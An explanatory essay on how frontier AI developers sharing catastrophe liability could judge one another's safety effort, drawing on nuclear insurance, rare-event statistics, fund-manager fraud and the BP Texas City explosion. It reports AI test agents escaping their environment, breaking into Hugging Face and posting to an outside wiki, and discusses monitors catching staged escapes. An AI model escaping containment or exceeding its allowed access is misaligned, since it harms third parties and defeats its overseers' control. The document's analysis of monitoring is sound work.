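# Monitoring safety effort when catastrophes are too rare to measure

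## Why firms that share liability must judge one another's effort

A liability pool is a group of firms that together pay for the damage any one of them causes. US nuclear operators belong to one by law. Lawyers and insurance researchers have recently proposed a similar pool for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Firms pool liability mainly so that victims can be compensated when a single firm could not afford to pay them. Pooling also gives each firm a stake in how carefully its rivals work, because it shares the cost of their accidents. Members could judge one another by counting accidents if these were common, but catastrophes may come once in decades or never. Members therefore have to judge safety effort, meaning what a firm spends and does to make a catastrophe less likely.

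The case for pooling liability starts from the judgment-proof problem. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. Victims bear the loss beyond what the firm can pay, so the firm has no financial reason to take that part into account. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives two yardsticks for how large the damages might be. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of harm, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

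Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe if it is careless, and a 0.1% chance if it is careful. The catastrophe would do $60 billion of damage. Becoming careful would cut the expected damage by 0.9% of $60 billion, or $540 million a year, so a safety programme that achieves this is worthwhile for society if it costs less than that. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected saving is $180 million a year. On purely financial grounds, it would reject a programme that cost $300 million a year.

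How badly real AI developers suffer from this problem is open to dispute. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company and asked which developers a bill of that size would ruin. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and would survive it. Many of the startups plausibly would not, and OpenAI's case was unclear because it depended on whether investors would provide the money. Those finances date from mid-2025 and quickly became outdated. Still, as late as October 2026, Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic had warned in its share prospectus of a catastrophic AI incident that could exceed insurance capacity. The answer also depends on the size of the disaster, since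 one as costly as a pandemic would bankrupt any of these companies.

If the invented developer joined a pool with four others, each also worth $20 billion, and the other members had to cover whatever the responsible firm could not, each of those four would owe $10 billion after the $60 billion accident. A careless member would cost each of the others an expected $100 million a year and a careful one $10 million, so each of the four would gain $90 million a year if the careless firm reformed. Those four gains and the firm's own $180 million add up to $540 million, the full social benefit. The pool shifts a loss from strangers to companies that understand the technology and have a reason to complain. This should lead to peer monitoring, in which firms watch one another because each would pay for another's accident.

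Pooling can also make matters worse through moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. This problem arises wherever there is insurance. If the five firms split every bill equally from the first dollar, the responsible firm would pay $12 billion instead of $20 billion, and its own gain from being careful would fall from $180 million a year to $108 million. Insurers guard against moral hazard by leaving the customer to pay the first part of any loss, charging riskier customers more, making cover conditional on particular precautions, and refusing claims from grossly negligent customers. All but the first of these require the insurer to know how the customer behaves.

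### The Price-Anderson system

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settles who compensates the public after an accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. It caps what the industry can owe. Below the cap, the money comes in two layers, whose current amounts appear in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last updated in mid-2025. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors.)

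The primary layer is ordinary insurance. The owners of each plant site pay an average of about $1.5 million a year for $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurance companies. If an accident at any site does more damage than that, the second layer requires every operator in the country to make a payment called a retrospective premium. Each operator owes at most about $158 million for each reactor it owns. It can also owe a 5% surcharge, about $7.9 million per reactor, if a court finds that claims may exceed both layers.

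The pool has 95 reactors, of which 94 are operating and one, at San Onofre in California, has shut down but still takes part. Their retrospective premiums total about $15 billion. With the primary layer and the surcharge included, about $16.3 billion would be available after a single accident, according to Mark Holt's *Price-Anderson Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

A company with one reactor could owe up to $165.9 million for a meltdown at another company's plant, and a company with ten could owe nearly $1.7 billion, even if neither had made a mistake. The Act limits collection to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the full amount would take almost seven years to pay.

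The charge in this layer is the same for every large reactor, however well it is run, so a good operator who wants to reduce its exposure can do little except make other operators' plants safer. Nuclear operators inspect one another, and Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the industry's mutual insurer makes membership of the inspecting body compulsory.

No operator has ever paid a retrospective premium under the Act, because no accident has used up the primary layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came closest. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, when the primary layer was $140 million. The part of the system that makes operators liable for one another's accidents has therefore produced no claims from which anyone could learn which operators are risky.

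The pooled liability is also capped. Above the cap, Congress decides whether to pay victims anything more, and critics have long called this a subsidy to the industry. Holt, writing for the Congressional Research Service, compares the cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation and damages to the public passed $90 billion, according to press reports. Liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Pooling therefore raises the level of damages at which the judgment-proof problem begins, but does not remove the problem.

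### Proposals for frontier AI developers

Friedman modeled shared residual liability on the state guaranty associations that stand behind American insurance companies, rather than on the nuclear pool. In these associations, the surviving insurers cover the obligations of one that fails. Under shared residual liability, a developer that causes a catastrophe pays first, with everything it has. The other frontier developers cover any remainder, in shares that reflect how risky each of them is. Friedman chose exhaustion of the responsible firm's ability to pay as the cleanest trigger because it works like a very large deductible and leaves that firm's own incentive unchanged, as in the invented pool above.

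Friedman then warns that this trigger might do harm if the bankrupted developer was close to an important safety discovery, or if its staff and assets would pass to someone less scrupulous. The alternatives are a fixed dollar threshold, a percentage of the firm's capacity, or a decision by a public authority. Each would use peers' money sooner, which brings back some moral hazard. Friedman would limit this, for instance by treating the peers' money as a loan that the responsible firm must repay.

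Friedman's central claim in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter statement of the proposal, is that firms with a stake in one another's failures would monitor and cooperate with one another before any accident happens. They might sign joint safety agreements, share tools for keeping AI systems under control, commission outside audits, or set up their own mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Friedman argues that even moral hazard could help, because firms that suspect a rival of growing reckless at their expense would have more reason to press it to stop.

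The argument is sound on why developers would want to monitor one another, but weaker on whether they could. Friedman relies on developers knowing more than regulators and being able to act faster. That is surely true of the technology in general, but it is much less obvious that a developer knows what goes on inside a secretive competitor. The scheme also needs courts to hold developers liable, and Friedman concedes that the threat of shared liability loses its force if courts rarely do.

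Trout, by contrast, thinks judgment-proofness matters, but less than the race for market share, the tendency of safety research to benefit competitors who did not pay for it, and the overconfidence of young companies. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident, and guesses that they would not. Trout supports this guess with intuition rather than evidence. If the guess is right, it also counts against Friedman, since executives who are unmoved by having to pay for their own accident may also be unmoved by having to pay part of the bill for a rival's. An institution that can inspect them and refuse them cover might change their behavior.

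Trout proposes to create such an institution by legally requiring developers to insure. Only the few developers at the very frontier would have to do so, and only against named catastrophic risks. Their cover would have to be around $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions for things such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

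Limited alternatives would push the largest developers toward forming a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its policyholders own. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested that a few might offer cover up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of perhaps 6% to 10% of the sum insured. The market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. The largest developers would normally respond by insuring themselves through captives, but the rule forbids that. They could then form a mutual or wait for the government to make commercial insurers offer cover jointly, at a higher price. Trout expects the threat of government action to encourage them to form a mutual. A mutual is attractive because its members bear one another's losses and have the expertise to examine one another. Trout argues that mutuals have historically done better than investor-owned insurers at preventing losses.

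Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, now suggests that the government first endorse a voluntary mutual, and mandate one only if developers fail to form it. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that helps insurers price AI risk, and so has a professional interest in the growth of this market, though the company did not fund the research.

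As of December 2026, no such pool appears to exist, either by law or by agreement among developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) still presented a developers' mutual and residual liability as possible parts of a hypothetical scheme. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) again argued for a mutual and described what it "would" do.

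### Outcomes and inputs

Both proposals assume that a rival developer or a jointly owned insurer can tell a careful member from a careless one. Neither can do so from past losses because, as Trout acknowledges, there is virtually no loss data on AI catastrophes. Trout also takes seriously a warning from the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that insurers will find it very hard to price one AI company's risk relative to another's. Trout's fallback is to base prices on things anyone can verify, such as the scale of a company's operations and the sectors that use its products. This crude pricing could still discourage developers from doing too much that is risky, but it would do little to make them more careful, since a careful firm and a careless firm of the same size would pay the same.

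Trout points out that in the 1970s, with very little data, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while the latest government report had said once in 20,000. But the estimate was an average for the industry, and an insurer could get the average right without knowing which plants were dangerous. Trout also points out that AI systems, unlike reactors, are cheap to stress-test while they are running. Members of a pool could therefore look at stress-test results instead of relying on the accident record.

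A car insurer can judge drivers by their claims and give a discount to someone who has gone ten years without one. This is outcome-based monitoring, which judges people or firms by the accidents and losses they have caused. The insurer can also put a device in the car that records how fast the customer drives and how hard they brake, and base the price on that. This practice, called telematics, is a form of input-based monitoring, which judges safety effort directly or through signs of it.

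A car insurer can use both inputs, such as how hard customers brake, and outcomes, such as crashes. With enough customers, it will soon see whether those who brake hard also crash more, and if they don't, it can stop charging them for it. Five AI developers insuring one another against a catastrophe that has never happened would have no claims to check their inputs against. They would have to rely on those inputs and find some other reason to believe they had picked the right ones.

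## How little a clean record shows

If no member of a pool has ever caused a catastrophe, the members can conclude that catastrophes do not happen every few months. A short calculation shows that they cannot conclude much more than that when the industry is young.

### The rule of three

Suppose every firm has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in any one year. If a firm-year is one firm operating for one year, the chance that n firm-years all pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p for which a clean record this long has less than a 5% chance, so the largest p they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the largest p they cannot rule out is about 3/n.

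Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons were then publishing series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. Eypasch applied the rule to these series and found that the true risk per operation could still be as high as 0.4% based on the largest series, or 12% based on the smallest.

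Five developers that go four years without a catastrophe have 20 clean firm-years, so the upper bound is 3/20, or 0.15 catastrophes per firm-year. (The approximation is a little rough for so short a record, and the exact figure is 0.14.) At 0.15, the five firms should expect three catastrophes in four years. Almost everyone thinks the danger is lower than that, but their reasons cannot come from the record. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per firm-year would take 300 clean firm-years, or 60 years for the five firms.

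Nuclear operators learn faster because there are so many reactors. The 94 now running in the United States build up 1,200 reactor-years in about 13 years. If those years were clean, they would be enough to reject the insurers' 1970s estimate of one serious incident in 400 reactor-years. But the operators would need more than 600 clean years to confirm that the risk was as low as the government's figure of one in 20,000.

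The rule of three gives a worst case. Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that decision-makers also want a best guess, and that dividing zero events by n gives zero, which isn't credible. They propose 2/(5n) instead. For 20 firm-years that is 2% a year, twice the careless firm's rate in the invented example. But the formula depends only on n, so five careful firms with clean records would get the same 2% estimate as five careless ones.

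### Clean years and clean inspections

To charge its members fairly, a pool has to tell the careful ones from the careless ones. In the earlier invented example, the careful firm has a yearly risk of 0.1% and the careless firm 1%, so their chances of a clean 20-year record are 98% and 82%. Such a record is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely from a careful firm as from a careless one.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the observer multiplies the odds that the firm is careful by this ratio, 1.2. Someone who started at even odds ends at 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. Being 95% sure takes odds of 19 to 1. Each clean year multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so reaching 19 to 1 from even odds takes about 326 clean years.

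Suppose the pool sends an inspector who passes a careful firm 80% of the time and a careless firm 30% of the time. One pass multiplies the odds that the firm is careful by 80/30, or about 2.7, which is roughly the same effect as 108 clean years.

| Evidence about one firm | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Odds multiplied by | An even guess becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean years | 99.6% | 96.1% | 1.04 | 51% |
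| 20 clean years | 98.0% | 81.8% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 326 clean years | 72.2% | 3.8% | 19 | 95% |
| 1 clean inspection | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 independent clean inspections | 51.2% | 2.7% | 19 | 95% |

These inspections are mediocre. About half of all careful firms would get at least one flag in three visits, so a pool that expelled members for a single flag would lose many careful members. The inspections are still much more informative than the accident record, because every visit produces a result. Each flag multiplies the odds that a firm is careless by 3.5, so two independent flags multiply them by about 12. That is slightly stronger evidence than an actual catastrophe, which multiplies them by 10.

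These figures assume that the inspections are independent. If three inspectors use the same checklist and it leaves out a careless firm's weak spot, the firm will pass all three times. The observer should then be about 73% sure, as after one inspection, rather than 95%. The figures also assume that firms don't game the inspections, since a firm that tidies up for the inspector passes more often without being any safer.

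The textbook *Statistics for Business* gives independent events and a constant probability as conditions for the rule of three, and frontier AI probably meets neither. Developers use similar methods and could share a flaw, so five firms' clean years may amount to fewer than five separate tests. Clean years with old models are also weak evidence about new ones. Inspection results also become outdated when models change, but an inspector can return when a new model is ready.

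The hardest assumption to defend is that the pool knows the 70% and 20% figures, which are invented for this example. A real pool would have to estimate them, and it could not do so by waiting to see which flagged firms had catastrophes.

### Deaths and treatments in hospitals

Medicine can get around this difficulty because researchers can test a treatment in large trials before anyone uses it to judge a hospital. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) used the results of such trials to compare outcome-based with input-based monitoring. The trials had shown that four kinds of drug, including aspirin and drugs that dissolve clots, reduce deaths after a heart attack. Mant and Hicks estimated that a hospital making the best use of all four might cut the death rate among its heart attack patients from 30% to 14%.

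They then imagined two hospitals that served identical populations and each admitted 450 heart attack patients a year. One gave none of the drugs and lost 30% of its patients. The other lost 25%, which they estimated meant it gave about 31% of the treatment it could have. An auditor comparing deaths would need 1,350 patients from each hospital, or three years of admissions, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, while an auditor comparing treatments would need 27 from each. If the death rates were 30% and 29%, the auditor would need 73 years of death records or four months of treatment records.

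Mant and Hicks made generous assumptions about how much the drugs help, which makes deaths look more informative than they are. More seriously, as they acknowledge, they counted only treatments with a proven effect, which makes deaths look less informative than they are. Hospitals also save lives through such things as the skill of the cardiac arrest team, which an audit of prescriptions would miss entirely but the death rate would at least reflect. Later research did not settle how closely care and death rates are related in practice. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* (2007), a systematic review of 36 studies, found that their results conflicted even when they used the same approach. For instance, one study found lower death rates in hospitals that followed good practice more closely, while another did not.

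The most important warning for AI developers is that monitoring a process makes no sense without evidence that it improves outcomes. The auditor can rely on 27 patients only because large trials have already shown which drugs work. A pool of developers has no such trials, so it would need other evidence for its choice of inputs, such as engineering analysis, stress tests or smaller accidents.

### How a hidden risk passes for skill

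A careless firm can have a clean record through luck, but its carelessness can also make it look better than its careful rivals, as happens in finance. Foster and Young (2010) proved in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled fund managers from unskilled ones.

Their earlier working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), explains the trick through an invented manager called Oz, who has no talent for investing but raises $100 million. Oz sells 111 bets on an event that has a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as a very large rise in the stock market. Each bet costs the buyer $100,000 and pays $1 million if the event happens. Oz puts the investors' money and the proceeds, about $111 million, into government bills that yield 4%. Nine times out of ten, the event does not happen and the fund ends the year with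 about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Otherwise, Oz has to pay out $111 million and the investors lose nearly everything.

Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees whether or not the fund crashes. Foster and Young show that an unskilled manager can imitate any run of above-market returns, and that the chance of doing so without a crash is one divided by the total excess growth. Beating the market by 3% a year for ten years multiplies the money by 1.34 relative to the market, so a faker survives that long with probability 1/1.34, or about 74%. Daily reporting of returns does not help investors, because the faker can spread the same risk over the days and have the same chance of surviving the decade.

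Foster and Young also considered changing the contract by paying the manager only at the end, making the manager invest in the fund, or imposing penalties for losses. Penalties work best in theory, but the manager has to set the penalty money aside in advance, and a skilled manager could have invested that money profitably on their own. Any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk also keeps out the skilled ones. Foster and Young conclude that investors need to see the manager's positions and strategy.

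A developer that neglects safety is in much the same position as Oz. If it saves $300 million a year by not running a safety programme, it reports that saving as profit in every year without a catastrophe, and shareholders may well mistake it for good management. The invented careless firm has a 90% chance of keeping a clean record for ten years, compared with 35% for Oz, so it is much harder to catch. The comparison is imperfect, because Oz can use financial markets to design exactly the risk the scheme requires, and a developer usually cannot. A developer may not intend to deceive anyone, but Foster and Young note that a manager who sincerely but wrongly believes in their own skill does investors as much harm as a con artist.

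*Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) is more hopeful about contracts. In its model, investors can deter hidden gambling with a long-term contract that adjusts the manager's payment dates in response to cumulative performance. But delay can help only if the hidden loss is likely to surface before the manager is paid. If a careless developer's bonuses were held back for ten years, a catastrophe would occur before payment only about one time in ten.

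### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Counting near misses is a compromise between waiting for disasters and judging effort directly, because near misses are still outcomes but happen more often. Suppose they are 50 times as frequent as catastrophes at both kinds of firm. The careful firm then averages one every 20 years and the careless firm one every two years. In any given year, the careful firm has a 95% chance of avoiding a near miss and the careless firm a 61% chance. An observer who starts out thinking a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless now needs only about six and a half years without a near miss to become 95% sure that it is careful.

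Firms usually report their own near misses, which is a problem because each report makes them look more careless. In this example, a single near miss multiplies the odds that a firm is careless by 10, just as a catastrophe would. A careful firm has a 28% chance of having at least one near miss in six and a half years. If it reports one, the observer's confidence that it is careful drops from 95% to about 66%.

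A careless firm can avoid this by underreporting its near misses. Suppose its near-miss rate is ten times that of a careful firm that reports every one. If the careless firm reports one in ten, the two reported rates are the same, and an observer can't use the counts to tell the firms apart. If it reports fewer than that, the careful firm looks worse, and the pool would charge that firm more for reporting honestly. The underreporting need not be deliberate, because a firm with poor monitoring will fail to notice many of its near misses.

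*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to draw lessons for AI. It treats reporter anonymity, the enforcement of reporting and what happens after a report as separate design choices. For a liability pool, this suggests keeping the people who learn from near misses separate from the people who set charges. But the pool would then lose much of its ability to use near-miss counts to distinguish between members.

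### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. Booth also noted that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, which suggests the breach was a near miss.

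In a pool's tally, the Hugging Face break-in would count as one near miss for one member. The investigations afterwards revealed far more, mostly about safety effort. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were doing things the tests did not allow, more than six weeks before the break-in on July 11. A security tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached its data. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). It has conceded that some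 of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

There may also have been earlier warnings. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. According to the employees, the executives added no new security measures and replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible.

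An inspector who saw the June 27 alarm and the response to it could have learned about the problem two weeks before the break-in, when there was still no incident to count. But it is easy to read too much into a warning in hindsight, because large companies receive many alarms and outsiders do not know how often staff at other developers dismiss similar ones. Before treating a missed warning as a sign of carelessness, a pool would also have to examine members that had no incident.

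Outsiders also learned less from this event than they might have. OpenAI gave three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, six days to examine it. They could look only at June 26 to July 13, although the activity had begun weeks before, and they could not use the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. Because there was so much material, they relied on one of OpenAI's own models, which had taken part in the incident, to read a lot of it.

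After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own past cybersecurity tests for near misses and urged other developers to do the same. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic's record had looked clean for about three months because nobody had searched it. PBS reported that two of the three organizations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered told the company they had not noticed either. Meta disclosed a similar event. A pool that simply counted incidents would now rate Anthropic below a developer that had the same problem but never looked for it.

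OpenAI had not disclosed another episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers made it public in September after finding about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such incidents. The framework would be voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

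## Choosing which signs of safety effort to observe

A process indicator is an observable sign of safety effort, such as a completed test, a staffing level or an overdue repair. A frontier AI developer produces thousands of these, and a liability pool can afford to check only a few. Oil and chemical companies faced the same choice decades earlier, and BP chose poor indicators.

### Injury rates at Texas City

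On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapor exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors in or near office trailers and injured another 180 people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its final report in 2007.

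BP's managers had judged safety at the refinery mainly by its injury rate, the number of recordable injuries each year per 100 full-time workers. A death counted the same as any other injury. In July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business, two months after a contractor fell to his death inside a tower. Three workers died that year, but BP still raised the site's bonuses. Senior executives considered intervening but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

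The CSB found that BP already had other figures that looked much worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and spills at the refinery rose from 399 to 607 a year. The refinery's closure rate for process safety tasks, which are meant to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases, fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The manager in charge of these tasks said the rate had dropped since BP took it out of the bonus formula in 2003. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the fixes that its incident investigations had called for.

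The injury rate didn't reflect any of this because most injuries at a refinery come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. A safety harness prevents a fall but does nothing about a corroded pipe or a broken gauge. Injuries are common enough to avoid the problem of sparse data, so a company can measure their rate quite precisely, but BP's injury rate was a poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe.

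BP then commissioned an outside review of all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker panel, concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign of good process safety at all five, which gave the company a "false sense of confidence". OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, also focused on injury rates. According to the CSB, it concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high and paid less attention to rare disasters.

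Texas City shows that a refinery can have a low injury rate and still be extremely dangerous. It is weaker evidence that leaks and overdue tasks predict explosions, because investigators looked for warning signs after they knew the outcome. The Baker panel found that all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice, yet the other four had no disaster on this scale. Leaks still matter, because a refinery explosion usually begins with a large leak of flammable material.

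### Leading and lagging indicators

After the explosion, the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union develop a standard set of process safety indicators. API published the first edition in 2010. The third edition, *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), sorts indicators into four tiers, from the most lagging to the most leading. A lagging indicator records a failure that has already happened, while a leading indicator measures whether the safeguards against failure are in place and working.

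*Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, explains the tiers in more detail. The table gives examples from the oil industry and a possible equivalent of each tier for an AI developer.

| Tier | At a refinery | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release that causes a death, an evacuation of the neighborhood, or a fire costing at least $100,000 | An AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's systems |
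| 2 | A smaller release, such as one that causes a fire costing between $2,500 and $100,000 | An agent escapes but does little damage |
| 3 | A challenge to the safety systems, such as pressure above the safe operating limit | A monitor blocks an agent that is trying to escape |
| 4 | The performance of safety management, such as overdue inspections or completed emergency drills | The share of known monitoring faults that the developer fixes on time |

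Tiers 1 and 2 have the same definitions everywhere, so that outsiders can compare companies. The event rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 people work in a year. A refinery with three Tier 1 events in 2 million hours (a year's work for about 1,000 people) has a rate of 0.3. Twenty-one companies with 91% of US refining capacity reported their 2011 figures to API (Keim, 2012, *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*).

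Companies choose their own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, because a plant that blends liquids needs different safeguards from one that runs violent reactions. API intends these indicators mainly for use inside each company. A liability pool can therefore compare its members only on the rarer events, which appear only after something has gone wrong. The best evidence of effort stays inside each company and can't be compared with evidence from the others. AI developers might find it easier to agree on common definitions for Tiers 3 and 4, since the developers are few and do similar work.

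Whether an indicator is leading or lagging matters less than one might expect, and the same event can be both. A blocked escape attempt, for instance, is a lagging sign that the agent misbehaved and a leading sign that the next agent might get through. Keim quoted the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who argued that the important thing is to measure how well the controls against disaster work.

### Four kinds of indicator

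The tiers rank indicators by how close they are to harm. Someone designing an inspection also needs to know what to ask for and whether to believe the answer. For that purpose it helps to sort indicators into resources, procedures, the working state of safeguards, and response to trouble. (Surveys and interviews about safety culture can supplement all of these.)

Resources are the staff, money and computing power that a firm devotes to safety. They matter because somebody has to run the tests and read the alarms. Before the explosion at Texas City, BP had cut the refinery's central training staff from 28 people to eight. An auditor with access to payrolls and computing logs can verify resources, but the public usually cannot. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded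 the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to that share.

Accurate spending figures can still overstate safety effort. Texas City's maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but the CSB found that much of the increase paid for unplanned shutdowns and broken equipment. An AI developer can also label work as safety research when its main effect is to make a product more reliable. A pool will probably learn more from a sudden cut in safety staff than from a large budget, because a firm can waste a large budget but cannot run tests without people or computers.

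Procedures include safety frameworks, required tests and sign-offs. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Procedures reduce risk by making someone look for danger before the firm goes ahead. They are also the easiest indicators to verify, since anyone can read a published framework and an auditor can check whether the right person signed a form.

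People can sign a form without doing the work. At Texas City, staff ticked off a safety review of where to put the office trailers, although nobody had seriously analyzed the hazard. They also ticked off startup steps they had not completed and certified an outdated version of the procedure as current. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on a similar problem in the Japanese nuclear industry before Fukushima, where people in the industry complied formally but habitually overlooked uncomfortable facts.

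The wording of an AI developer's procedure can affect whether an inspector is able to check compliance. xAI's late-2025 framework described thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", so an inspector could never find xAI in breach of that sentence. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, ruled out deploying a model with "High" capabilities until the company had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An inspector can at least ask who decided that the reduction was sufficient, and on what evidence.

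The condition of safeguards is the sign most directly linked to catastrophe. It covers how much of the firm's activity a safeguard protects, how often the safeguard fails, and how long known faults have gone unrepaired. BP restarted the Texas City tower even though workers had reported faults in its level gauge and a pressure valve. An inspector who asked for a list of unrepaired instruments could have seen the danger without knowing anything about BP's budget or culture.

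To verify this kind of indicator, someone has to run tests inside the firm. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and sometimes chaos testing, in which they deliberately cause faults to see whether the system copes. Their advice concerns companies that use AI agents, but a pool could apply it to developers. The pool could stage escape attempts by agents in a test environment and count how many the developer's monitor catches. It should also check how much of the developer's testing the monitor covers, since a monitor that catches everything is of little use if the developer switches it off for new models.

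A low failure count can mean that the firm has run few tests. The rule of three applies here too. At the same 95% confidence level, a monitor that catches all of ten staged attempts could still miss up to 26% of such attempts, while one that catches all of 1,000 would miss at most about 0.3%. A pool should always ask for the number of tests alongside the number of failures. It should also check that the staged attempts resemble what a capable agent would do.

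Response to trouble means how long a firm takes to detect, report and repair a problem. Fast responses limit the damage, and repairs make a repeat less likely. Before the explosion at Texas City, the vent stack there had released dangerous material eight times. BP and the previous owner, Amoco, did not record three of these releases in any database, and they investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

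Time stamps in alarm systems and messages allow an auditor to check response times, and victims can sometimes provide an independent date. OpenAI took 23 days after its security alarm of June 27, 2026 to find evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. But an average response time leaves out every problem that the firm never noticed. If a developer starts the clock when it discovers an incident, a break-in that went unseen for three months and took a day to fix counts as a one-day response. A developer can also close a case without fixing the cause. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured technical investigation before settling a major claim. For smaller incidents, an inspector could test whether the faults in a sample of closed cases are gone.

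### The Responsible Care studies

Many industries have safety programmes, and a pool would save a lot of work if it could just check which firms belonged to one. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is a good test of whether that would work. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade association, launched it in 1989 to restore the industry's reputation after the Bhopal disaster in India killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport, but they could set their own targets. They also assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

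King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used federal data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

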